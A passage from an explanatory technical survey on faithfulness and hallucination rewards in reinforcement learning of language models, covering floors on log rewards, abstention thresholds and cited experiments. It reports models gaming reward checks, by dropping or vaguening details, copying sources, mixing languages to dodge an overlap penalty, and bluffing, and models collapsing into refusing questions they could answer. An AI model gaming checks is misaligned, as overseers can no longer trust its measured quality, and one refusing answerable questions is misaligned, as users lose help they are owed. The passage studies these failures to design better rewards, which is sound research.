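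Some variants skip the division. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues subtract only the group average when they train for factuality. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract the average of the other answers' rewards, which multiplies all the advantages by G/(G − 1) and otherwise gives the same result. Without the division, the gap between the advantages of the answers scoring 0.99 and 0.50 stays the same however bad the worst answer is, but the penalty on the worst answer has no limit. If that answer scored 0.000001, its advantage would be −10.2, and one prompt could outweigh many others in the same update. The scale of the reward also matters again, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the updates larger and weakens the KL penalty by comparison.

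The missing division may also help explain why raw probabilities failed on long answers in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments. Dividing would have enlarged the tiny differences between those probabilities, although any constant that the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero would have limited this effect. The most probable answer would then have dominated the group, as the least probable one does under the logarithm.

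Dividing rescales the total reward as a whole, so it doesn't solve the weighting problem that Liu and colleagues describe. If the total includes log p and a relevance rating between 0 and 1, a single p of 0.01 still makes differences in relevance almost negligible.

### Floors and limits

The simplest fix is a floor, which replaces log p with log max(p, ε) so that any score below ε counts as ε. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* sets ε to 0.000001, which prevents an infinite penalty but would leave the four-answer example unchanged. A floor of 0.1 would reduce the mediocre answer's advantage from +0.35 to +0.09, and a floor of 0.2 would reduce it to −0.14, so training would no longer reinforce that answer.

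A high floor removes the logarithm's main benefit. All scores below the floor earn the same reward, so if every answer in a group falls there, the model learns nothing about faithfulness from that group. A high floor also weakens the guarantee that summaries with very low scores nearly disappear under a moderate KL penalty. In the earlier example with α = 0.2, the best policy weights each summary by p to the power (1 − α)/α, which is p⁴. A summary scoring 0.01 therefore became a hundred thousand times less likely than a fully supported one, although the starting model wrote it a thousand times as often. With a floor of 0.1, its weight would be 0.1⁴ instead of 0.01⁴, and it would be only ten times less likely.

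When a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, repeated votes can set a floor for the logarithmic reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* does this with GPT-5 Mini, whose probabilities were not available. It collects ten verdicts per answer and sets the reward to log((m + 1)/12), where m is the number of yes verdicts. An answer with no yes verdicts gets −2.48 instead of minus infinity. This method requires ten calls to the judge per answer, and it usually can't distinguish a probability well below one in ten from zero.

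Li and colleagues' clipping at the level of guessing works like a floor. It let agents with the linear reward learn about 23 more routes, but agents with the logarithmic reward learned only about 1.5 more, and their accuracy at counting objects fell by about 3.5 points. Ignoring too much of the lower range can be as harmful as magnifying it. On the digit task, Li and colleagues also tried p⁶, which suppresses noise at low scores even more than p does. It performed poorly because it gives nearly the same reward to every score from 0 to 0.5.

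A linear or sigmoid reward limits the penalty without needing a floor, but it puts less pressure on the model to improve very bad outputs. Raising the score p from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to a reward of p, but 2.30 to a reward of log p. The logarithmic reward's stronger pressure is worth having if the designer cares most about eliminating clear fabrications and the classifier can tell a poor summary from a terrible one.

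It therefore makes sense to set the floor according to how accurate the classifier is at low scores. People could check samples of outputs that score around 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If the source supports about the same share of claims in all three samples, the differences between those scores are mostly noise, and a floor of 0.1 loses very little information. If the outputs get steadily worse as the score falls, a lower floor lets training use those differences.

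## How does a faithfulness reward produce short, vague or copied text?

A model can raise the faithfulness score of its summaries without understanding the source better or telling the reader more. Leaving out a doubtful claim, replacing it with a broader one, or quoting the source instead usually raises the expected score.

Suppose a model summarizes an article about a theft. The table shows the summary as details are removed one at a time, starting with the least certain. The probabilities that the article supports each detail are invented and independent: 0.75 for the value of the paintings, 0.8 for the time, 0.9 each for the city and the number of paintings, and 0.98 for the theft itself.

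| Summary | Probability that all of it is supported | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves took three paintings worth £2 million from a museum in Leeds on Tuesday night. | 0.48 | −0.74 |
| Thieves took three paintings from a museum in Leeds on Tuesday night. | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| Thieves took three paintings from a museum in Leeds. | 0.79 | −0.23 |
| Thieves took three paintings from a museum. | 0.88 | −0.13 |
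| Thieves took paintings from a museum. | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| A crime took place at a museum. | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The last step replaces a claim with a broader one. If thieves took paintings from a museum, then a crime took place there, so the broader claim is at least as likely to be right.

In training, a quarter of the summaries that state a value get it wrong and score badly, so summaries that leave it out earn more on average. Correcting the value would raise the score just as much, and the article may well contain the right figure. But omission is probably easier to learn, because it works for every article, while correcting a value requires the model to find the right figure in each new one.

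A model that copies sentences from an article can keep their names and numbers and still be faithful, because an article supports its own sentences almost by definition. *FEQA* (2020), which introduces a faithfulness metric based on question answering, observes that summarizers that copy sentences are largely faithful, and that factual errors become more frequent the more a summary rewords its source.

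### Shorter news summaries

Roit and colleagues ran an early and well-documented summarization experiment that tested how strongly a faithfulness reward pushes models toward short, vague or copied text. They used T5, a family of language models from Google, and XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. They first trained the models to imitate these opening sentences, which often contain background that the source doesn't support. They then continued training with log p as the reward and a KL penalty.

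The table shows results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The last three rows are human ratings of summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary.

| | Starting model | Stronger penalty (α = 0.2) | Weaker penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries accepted by the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
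| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

Summaries were 18% shorter with the weaker penalty. The two models also differ in sampling temperature, but a wider search over both settings still found that summaries got shorter as the penalty got weaker. Roit and colleagues attribute this to the model mentioning fewer details to avoid inconsistencies.

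To find out what had changed, they compared the summaries that the model with the stronger penalty wrote for 200 articles at successive points in training. In 60 cases, the classifier's verdict changed between two of these points, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of these cases the later summary dropped a detail, and in 13 it replaced a detail with a broader description. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" in one version had "returned to Earth" in the next. In a story about a boy's death at a water park, the later summary still reported two arrests but no longer mentioned that they were on suspicion of manslaughter.

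The model did more than delete and generalize, though. Sixteen of the changes altered what the summary claimed had happened, and eight replaced one person or detail with another. These categories overlap because some summaries changed in more than one way. The analysis didn't cover the model with the weaker penalty, but that model shortened its summaries further, so it may have relied on omission even more.

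The summaries did become more accurate. The share that raters considered fully supported rose by 29 points, almost as much as the 31-point rise measured by the classifier, although the raters were much stricter throughout. Roit and colleagues also used the same classifier to remove unsupported summaries from the training data, without reinforcement learning. Raters considered only 31.3% of that model's summaries fully supported, which is within the margin of error of the starting model's 27.3%.

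Raters also judged the shorter summaries more concise and more likely to capture the main idea, so brevity is not in itself a failure. If a starting model routinely adds unsupported details, removing them improves its summaries. But the rating questions were unlikely to detect a loss of useful detail. A summary counted as concise if it contained only the article's central information, so dropping a detail could only help. For the main idea, raters judged only whether the summary captured it, regardless of how much it said about it. A summary that leaves out the reason for an arrest could still do well on both questions.

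The improvement on the main idea is harder to explain by omission, because removing details doesn't add a missing main idea. Fewer errors might explain it. Raters were told that a summary can get key details so wrong that the main idea is lost, so a more accurate summary would also do better on this question.

Most raters still considered 39 of the 100 summaries from the model with the weaker penalty unsupported, and 28 of those contained a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador when the article gave him no title. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. Training removes details that lower the classifier's score, so it can leave errors in place and remove accurate details that readers need.

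If summaries get shorter because longer ones risk more errors, they should shrink less when the starting model makes few errors. Roit and colleagues also trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. The classifier accepted 94.1% of its summaries before this training and 99.4% after it, and the summaries became only 4% shorter. This fits the explanation, although Reddit posts differ from news articles in other ways too.

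Under the settings with the stronger penalty, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, degenerated to writing summaries about half as long as the reference summaries. The summaries of the two larger models changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A larger model may be better at scoring well on the classifier while keeping the KL penalty low. The KL penalty may also be weaker for a small model, because its reference model is equally small and may not assign uninformative summaries a much lower probability than good ones.

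### Copying instead of writing

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) examined whether improvements in faithfulness came from copying by comparing summarization systems with a control that copied from the source to the same degree. Several then-recent methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat the control. However, copying isn't the only way to improve faithfulness. The paper's own system was more faithful than the control at the same level of copying and, on two datasets, more faithful than a baseline that copied more.

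The XSum models hardly copied. Even with the weaker penalty, a measure similar to the average length of a copied run of words rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. Their starting model had learned to write a single sentence in its own words, so training had far fewer copied summaries to reinforce than it would with a model that already copies a lot.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models of this kind in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. The models did retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering a question using passages found by a search. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that a classifier labeled as supported by the passages. The researchers counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words taken from the passages.

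If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for the sentences that the model writes itself, then the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

The reward rises with ρ, the share of copied sentences, as long as copied sentences are supported more often than the others. When Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, answered factual questions from the ASQA dataset, the classifier accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of the others. Raising the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% would therefore raise the reward from 0.87 to 0.94, even if the model's own sentences were no more accurate.

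The classifier gives copied sentences higher scores, and they are in fact less likely to contain errors. In a separate collection of 131,087 sentences that people had checked, 1.9% of the copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2% of the others. But an answer made up of accurate quotations can still fail to answer the question. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested it on ASQA. The last column of the table shows how many of the expected short answers appeared in the model's output.

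| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 20.2% |

An "empty" sentence is one the classifier accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table shows empty sentences as a share of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

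GRPO alone nearly maximized the reward with answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. The reward is an average over sentences, so a single copied sentence can earn the maximum. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers still became shorter and emptier. The copying penalty reduced copying to less than a third of its original level, but about two-thirds of the supported sentences the model wrote itself were now empty, and most of its answers were refusals.

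Each of these results comes from a single training run at one penalty strength. Pham and colleagues argue from the formula for the best policy that a stronger KL penalty would just shrink the copying and the gain in reward together, but they didn't test this. The KL penalty also didn't hold copying steady in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of copied words rose from 40.3% to 49.4%, averaged over five sets of questions.

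### One penalty after another

Copying was also the first problem that Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) met when they trained INS-S1, a family of insurance models built at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They describe the work in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. To reduce hallucination, they based a reward on the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier from the software company Vectara. HHEM scores a summary from 0 to 1 for its agreement with the source. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that do.

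Zhu and colleagues went through four versions of the reward:

1. The first used the HHEM score alone, and the model started copying text from the prompt word for word.
2. The second added a penalty for sharing too many runs of words with the prompt. The model then mixed Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check.
3. The third required the output to stay in one language, and the model fell into repetitive sentence structures.
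4. The fourth added a penalty for repetitive patterns.

Mixing languages can evade an overlap check because the check compares words, not meanings. For example, a check might look for copied runs of four or more words. If the model copies the phrase "the policy covers surgery after ninety days" but replaces "surgery" with the Chinese word, the longest copied run is three words. The check finds nothing, although the phrase means the same.

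The finished model, with 32 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from. Its average score on tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 78.7. But the 0.6% was measured with the same metric used to compute the reward. The whole difference also can't be attributed to the reward, because INS-S1 had first gone through supervised training on data that included examples meant to reduce hallucination.

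A model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less. Vectara publishes each model's hallucination rate with its average summary length and the share of articles it summarized. Zhu and colleagues report neither of these other figures with the 0.6% rate.

They did run a blind comparison on real customer questions, using a larger INS-S1 model with 235 billion parameters, which scored 92.5% for factuality against 89.6% for a general model of the same size. The two models' answers were about the same length. This is better evidence that the model is useful, but both models had received further training for the business, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the HHEM reward or the penalties.

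Each of the first three rewards had a flaw that training could exploit, and the fourth may have one too. Developers who patch failures one at a time stop when they no longer notice new ones. The failures in this sequence are easy to notice, because anyone reading the output can see that it mixes languages or repeats itself. But if a summary of an insurance policy leaves out an exclusion, readers can only notice by comparing the summary with the policy, so omissions could have survived all four versions.

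Zhu and colleagues give no hallucination rates for the individual versions, which makes the penalties hard to evaluate. If the first version had reached 0.3% by copying and the rate had then risen to 0.6%, the penalties would have reduced measured faithfulness in exchange for better writing. If the rate had instead fallen steadily from 1.5%, they might have helped the model become more faithful. Reporting length and copying for each version would show whether a new penalty had removed a shortcut or only replaced it with another. Pham and colleagues could see that their penalty for copying had led to emptier answers because they measured both in every run.

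### Giving shortcuts no credit

Another approach is to change what earns the reward in the first place. The method that Pham and colleagues propose, called Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A copied or empty sentence gets no credit, and neither does one with a support probability p of 0.5 or less. Any other sentence gets

1 + log₂ p.

This is a logarithmic reward with a floor. It rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1.

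The method then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all the sentences in the group of answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it hardly distinguishes good sentences from copied ones. Counting only the sentences in the starting models' answers whose likelihood it would have changed, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, non-empty ones that the models wrote themselves. Comparing sentences instead ensures that a copied or empty sentence never gets a positive advantage.

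Pham and colleagues tested this on four models and five question sets. In the median case, the share of unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Copying and empty sentences became less common in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Automatic judges not used in training produced these figures. People who checked answers from one of the models found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

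Another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B replaced the logarithm with a flat credit of 1 for every sentence that passes the tests. The error rate rose on all five sets of questions, from 3.4% to 4.1% on one of them, while the rates of copying and empty sentences stayed about the same. Removing the test for copying raised the share of copied words from 22.2% to 33.3%, and removing the test for empty sentences raised their share from 13.3% to 19.1%. In this model, then, the logarithm made the sentences somewhat more accurate, but the explicit tests limited copying and empty sentences.

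The copying test looks for identical words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing and can earn full credit. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that the trained model's answers had fewer near-copies than the starting model's in 17 of the 20 combinations. The method also doesn't require an answer to cover the whole question, since the credit for a sentence doesn't depend on how many others there are. Pham and colleagues point out that some applications call for verbatim quotation, and an ordinary faithfulness reward may already suit those.

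## When does a hallucination penalty teach a model not to answer?

A model that leaves out doubtful claims can end up making no claims at all. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, for example, most of their model's answers became refusals. Abstaining, or declining to answer, is often the right choice because a wrong answer can do more harm than "I don't know". How well a model learns when to abstain depends partly on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

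Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns on average

q − c(1 − q),

which is above zero only if

q > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than not answering if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, the model needs a more than 75% chance of being right, and with c = 9, more than 90%. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

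The same reasoning works for any three rewards. If a right answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, the threshold is (A − W) / (R − W). Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer therefore set the same 75% threshold as c = 3, although none of them is negative.

### When abstention gets a perfect score

"I don't know" makes no claim that a source could contradict, so a metric that checks only for contradictions gives it a score of 1. Some entailment classifiers might also score it close to 1. If an abstention scores exactly 1, no answer can score higher. A correct answer that scores 0.99 earns about 0.01 less reward, whether the reward is p or log p, so the model maximizes its reward by never answering. This problem depends on the metric, since the smoothed precision F/(T + 1) gives an abstention a score of 0.

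A designer could add a bonus of 0.5 for attempting an answer. Suppose that an attempt scores 0.99 if it is right, which happens with probability q, and 0.01 if it is wrong. With p as the reward, answering beats abstaining if

0.5 + 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) > 1, or q > 0.50.

With log p, an abstention earns log 1 = 0, and the condition becomes

0.5 + q log 0.99 + (1 − q) log 0.01 > 0, or q > 0.89.

A right answer scores 0.49 more than abstaining under either reward. A wrong answer scores 0.49 less than abstaining with p and 4.11 less with log p, so the logarithm raises the effective penalty c from 1 to 8.4.

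This is a derivation from invented scores, not an experimental result. The threshold also depends on how low the classifier scores wrong answers:

| Score of a wrong answer | Threshold with p | Threshold with log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 93% |

With log p as the reward, a classifier that gives wrong answers lower scores makes the model more cautious, even if it detects errors no better. Setting a minimum score of 0.1 would limit the confidence the model needs for answering to beat abstaining to 79%. If wrong answers score 0.01, raising the bonus for answering to 2.31 would bring that threshold back to 50%, but a bonus above 4.61 would make even a certainly wrong answer better than abstaining.

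### Rewarding only correct answers

If a reward treats abstentions and wrong answers alike, the threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a two-valued reward of this kind with a three-valued one. The two-valued reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The three-valued reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so c was 1.

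GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the two-valued reward gives them all −1, and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward gives abstentions 0, so they have a positive advantage over the wrong answers. They can lose that advantage if the group also contains correct answers. With five correct answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average reward is 0.5, so training discourages abstaining. With one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training still encourages it.

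The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model received passages from a search with each question. The abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

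The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. With the three-valued reward, the rate of correct answers was 7.8 points lower and the rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. If the two models otherwise answered alike, only about a fifth of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer, which is a good trade at c = 1.

Wei and colleagues rank their models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average three-valued reward, so the model trained on that reward was bound to score higher if training worked at all. Someone who valued a correct answer much more than avoiding a wrong one might still prefer the other model.

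### How abstention spreads to questions a model can answer

Chow's rule describes the best policy, but training may not find it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model can instead learn to refuse every question, even those it would almost always get right.

One of their simulations has two equally common kinds of question. The model gets easy ones right 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. With a wrong-answer penalty of c = 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 82%, so it should answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model would learn the right policy if it could adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question. But a neural network uses the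 same parameters for many questions, so an update that discourages answering hard questions can discourage answering easy ones too. Here the hard questions push against answering more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones push toward it.

Once the model rarely answers, few of its samples could help reverse the change. If it answers a question once in a thousand attempts, over 99% of groups of eight samples contain only abstentions. These all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them about what an answer would have earned. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the average update per sampled answer, because the system must generate many more samples to find each useful group.

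The KL penalty might seem to protect against this, since it pulls the policy back toward a reference model that does answer. But its pull fades along with the reward's. Let s be the probability of answering, v its log-odds, v₀ the log-odds in the reference model, and m the average gain from answering. For a single question, the combined push on v is

s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, which makes both terms about 250 times smaller in the second case.

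The usual KL penalty also does little to discourage a model from refusing everything. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the divergence of a model that always refuses is log(1/0.12), or 2.12. With β = 0.04, the penalty is only 0.085, while answering 88% of the questions in the simulation loses about 1.3 on average. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(π_ref ‖ π), would discourage refusal more strongly, because that divergence grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

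Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short trivia questions, mixing easy and hard ones so that answering everything would lose on average. The model's first token had to mark either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. In all three runs, the median probability on 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, and to 0.00002 or less by update 8,000. When the researchers made the model answer these questions, it was right 94–97% of the time.

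A control run shows that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. With that signal removed and everything else unchanged, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was nearly zero.

The average reward can hide this failure. If a model starts out answering every question and its average reward is negative, the average rises toward zero as the model stops answering. A developer who tracks only the average will see what looks like steady improvement.

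GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty when a group contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions. The answer's advantage is then +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, so the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The logarithm's effective penalty of 8.4 would disappear in the same way, and the model would need no more certainty to answer under log p than under p. The division didn't cause the collapse of the 1.5B model, however, because that experiment used an estimator without it.

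The three-valued reward in *TruthRL* did not lead to such a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question may not have earned a negative average reward on its training data. That would require the training questions to have been easier than those in the four test sets, where the untrained Llama model was wrong more often than right. Another possible reason is that the collapse experiments forced the model to choose between answering and refusing at the first token. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals that a model writes freely.

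### When over-abstention is temporary

A model can recover if its answers improve before it stops answering. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. They used GRPO without the division. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering earns the same average reward as saying "I don't know" when c = 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

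| Penalty c | Accuracy needed | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (two runs) | 90% | 99% or more in both |

In the run at c = 2.93, the model started below the required 75% accuracy but passed it within 40 steps, while it was still answering often enough to benefit. At c = 9.38, accuracy rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the required 90%. Answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80.

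At least part of the improvement was real and not just a result of the model skipping hard problems. Accuracy also rose to 79% in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model almost never abstained.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of improvement more directly on a logic task, although the safe choice there was to bluff rather than abstain. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. It could bluff by claiming without proof that the conclusion followed, which earned a guaranteed reward, or try to show that it didn't, which earned a larger reward only if the demonstration was valid. When bluffing earned slightly more on average, the share of honest verdicts in four runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In all four,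 the share of honest verdicts fell to 1% or less because better attempts no longer earned more.

This may also explain an earlier result. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) saw excessive abstention fade under one penalty and become universal under a harsher one. A model can also recover after a long period of abstaining. Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten updates, abstained for about 6,000, and then began answering again. By the end of training, its median probability of answering the easy questions was back to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so it still tended to abstain on some of them. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training for thousands of updates in the hope of a recovery.

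A safer approach is to start with a small penalty and increase it once the model's accuracy exceeds the new threshold. On a harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for valid proofs and demonstrations, then changed the rewards to make bluffing more attractive. The model ended up 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for a model trained on the changed rewards from the start. The researchers did not test this schedule on abstention.

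### Setting the reward by the model's starting ability

A fixed penalty ignores how good the model already is. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, set the rewards from the starting model's rates of correct answers, x₀, and hallucinations, y₀. A correct response earns y₀, a refusal of an answerable question earns 0, and a hallucination earns −x₀. The effective penalty is x₀/y₀, so on a question with enough evidence, answering pays above

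q = x₀ / (x₀ + y₀).

A model that starts out more reliable therefore faces a higher threshold. Gui and colleagues trained models on MuSiQue-Full, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 54.1% of the test questions correctly and hallucinated on 32.8%, which would give a threshold of 62%. Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% correctly and hallucinated on 16.3%, which would give a threshold of 78%.

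The formula also makes the starting model's average reward exactly zero, since x₀y₀ − y₀x₀ = 0, but the model could still collapse into refusing every question. Some training questions lack a necessary document, and refusing one of those counts as correct and earns y₀. A model that refused everything would therefore earn more than the starting model, although less than one that could tell which questions lacked a document.

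*FaithRL* also checks each reasoning step against the evidence needed for the question. It credits only the supported steps in an answer with a positive advantage and penalizes only the unsupported steps in an answer with a negative one. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions. "Correct" includes refusing a question that lacks evidence, and the remaining responses are false refusals.

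| Training | Correct | Hallucinated | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| *TruthRL*'s three-valued reward | 82.2% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Ability-based reward alone | 79.8% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Ability-based reward and step checks | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

The ability-based reward alone did no better overall than the fixed three-valued reward. It reduced hallucinations by another half point but also reduced correct responses by 2.4 points. On Gui and colleagues' combined score, it reached 43.0, compared with 43.3 for the fixed reward and 51.8 for the full method. Most of *FaithRL*'s advantage in this model thus depended on adding the step checks, which require knowing in advance which documents contain the evidence.

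### Adjusting the reward during training

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia repeatedly. Refusing is easy to learn because it takes much less work than searching. They first used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount for refusing, so the threshold for answering equals the refusal reward. They gave one set of models 5,000 examples of successful searching before this training and gave another set none.

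| Refusal reward | From scratch: refused / correct | With examples first: refused / correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% / 49.3% | 1.2% / 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% / 0% | not reported |
| 0.2 | 92.1% / 0% | 23.9% / 48.8% |
| 0.8 | not reported | 44.1% / 42.6% |

A refusal reward of 0.05 led the untrained model to refuse almost everything, though it should only discourage answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. When refusing earned nothing, the same model learned to answer about half the questions correctly. Early in training, its searches probably failed so often that many groups contained only refusals and wrong answers. If the normalization includes the usual division by the standard deviation, it would magnify the refusal reward in these groups, as it magnified the small prediction reward in Wang's household tasks. A reward of 0.05 would then give refusing the same advantage over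 a wrong answer as a reward of 0.5.

Their method, AWA-RL, gives each question its own refusal reward and corrects it as training proceeds. Before this training, another copy of the model, trained without any reward for refusing, attempts each question to estimate its success rate p. The basic refusal reward is

1 − p^γ,

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value encourages more answering. A minimum of 0.05 for p keeps the model trying questions that it has never answered. At γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, refusing earns 0.02 on a question with a 90% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.45 at 5%. If the estimate is accurate, answering pays above a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% at γ = 1.

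The correction compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share expected from the success rates. If the model refuses more often than expected, the refusal reward falls toward −1, and if it refuses less often, the reward rises toward 1. Suppose the expected share is 25% and the actual share is 50%. For the question with a 30% success rate, the refusal reward drops from 0.21 to −0.19, so refusing now earns less than a wrong answer.

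The correction has to take effect early, because a group of only refusals still provides no training signal. In the experiments, refusal rates leveled off within 20 to 30 updates instead of rising to 100%.

With examples beforehand and γ = 0.2, the model refused 19.2% of questions and answered 52.9% correctly. When it answered, it was right 66.2% of the time, up from 55.9% without a refusal reward. The fixed reward of 0.2 did worse on all three measures, with more refusals (23.9%), fewer correct answers (48.8%) and lower accuracy when answering (64.9%). Zhang and colleagues picked γ by comparing results on the same benchmarks, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

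Adding unanswerable questions to the training data without changing the reward was an unreliable way to control abstention. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, while the one that had seen examples refused only 1.8%.

### Could the model have answered?

Two models can have the same refusal rate even though one withholds mostly wrong answers and the other mostly right ones. A researcher can tell them apart by making each model answer the questions it refused. A refusal is warranted if the chance of a correct answer is below c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer, and is an evasion if the chance is above that, though "evasion" does not imply intent. Refusing a question with a 60% chance of success is therefore warranted if the penalty is large enough.

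The collapsed 1.5B model is a clear case of evasion. Che and colleagues sampled 256 forced answers to each of the 500 easy questions, and at every check the model's accuracy was above the threshold on at least 432 of the questions. In the maths experiment with the highest penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At c = 2.93, by contrast, it refused 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and 1% of the others, so it mostly abstained when it should have.

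A very high refusal rate can also be warranted. On MuSiQue without search results, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained by Wei and colleagues abstained on 91% of questions. The version rewarded only for correctness answered nearly all of them and was right only 13.2% of the time. But the model that abstained more got 3.6% right, so it also abstained on most of the questions that the other version could answer.

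Tests of whether a model could have answered a question don't all measure the same ability. Wei and colleagues classify a question as outside a model's knowledge only if none of 256 sampled answers is correct. A question with 20 correct answers therefore counts as known, even though the model would usually get it wrong. Gui and colleagues instead remove a necessary document, which makes refusal correct by construction. When the documents are complete but the model cannot combine them, Gui and colleagues count its refusal as false, although a forced answer would probably be wrong.

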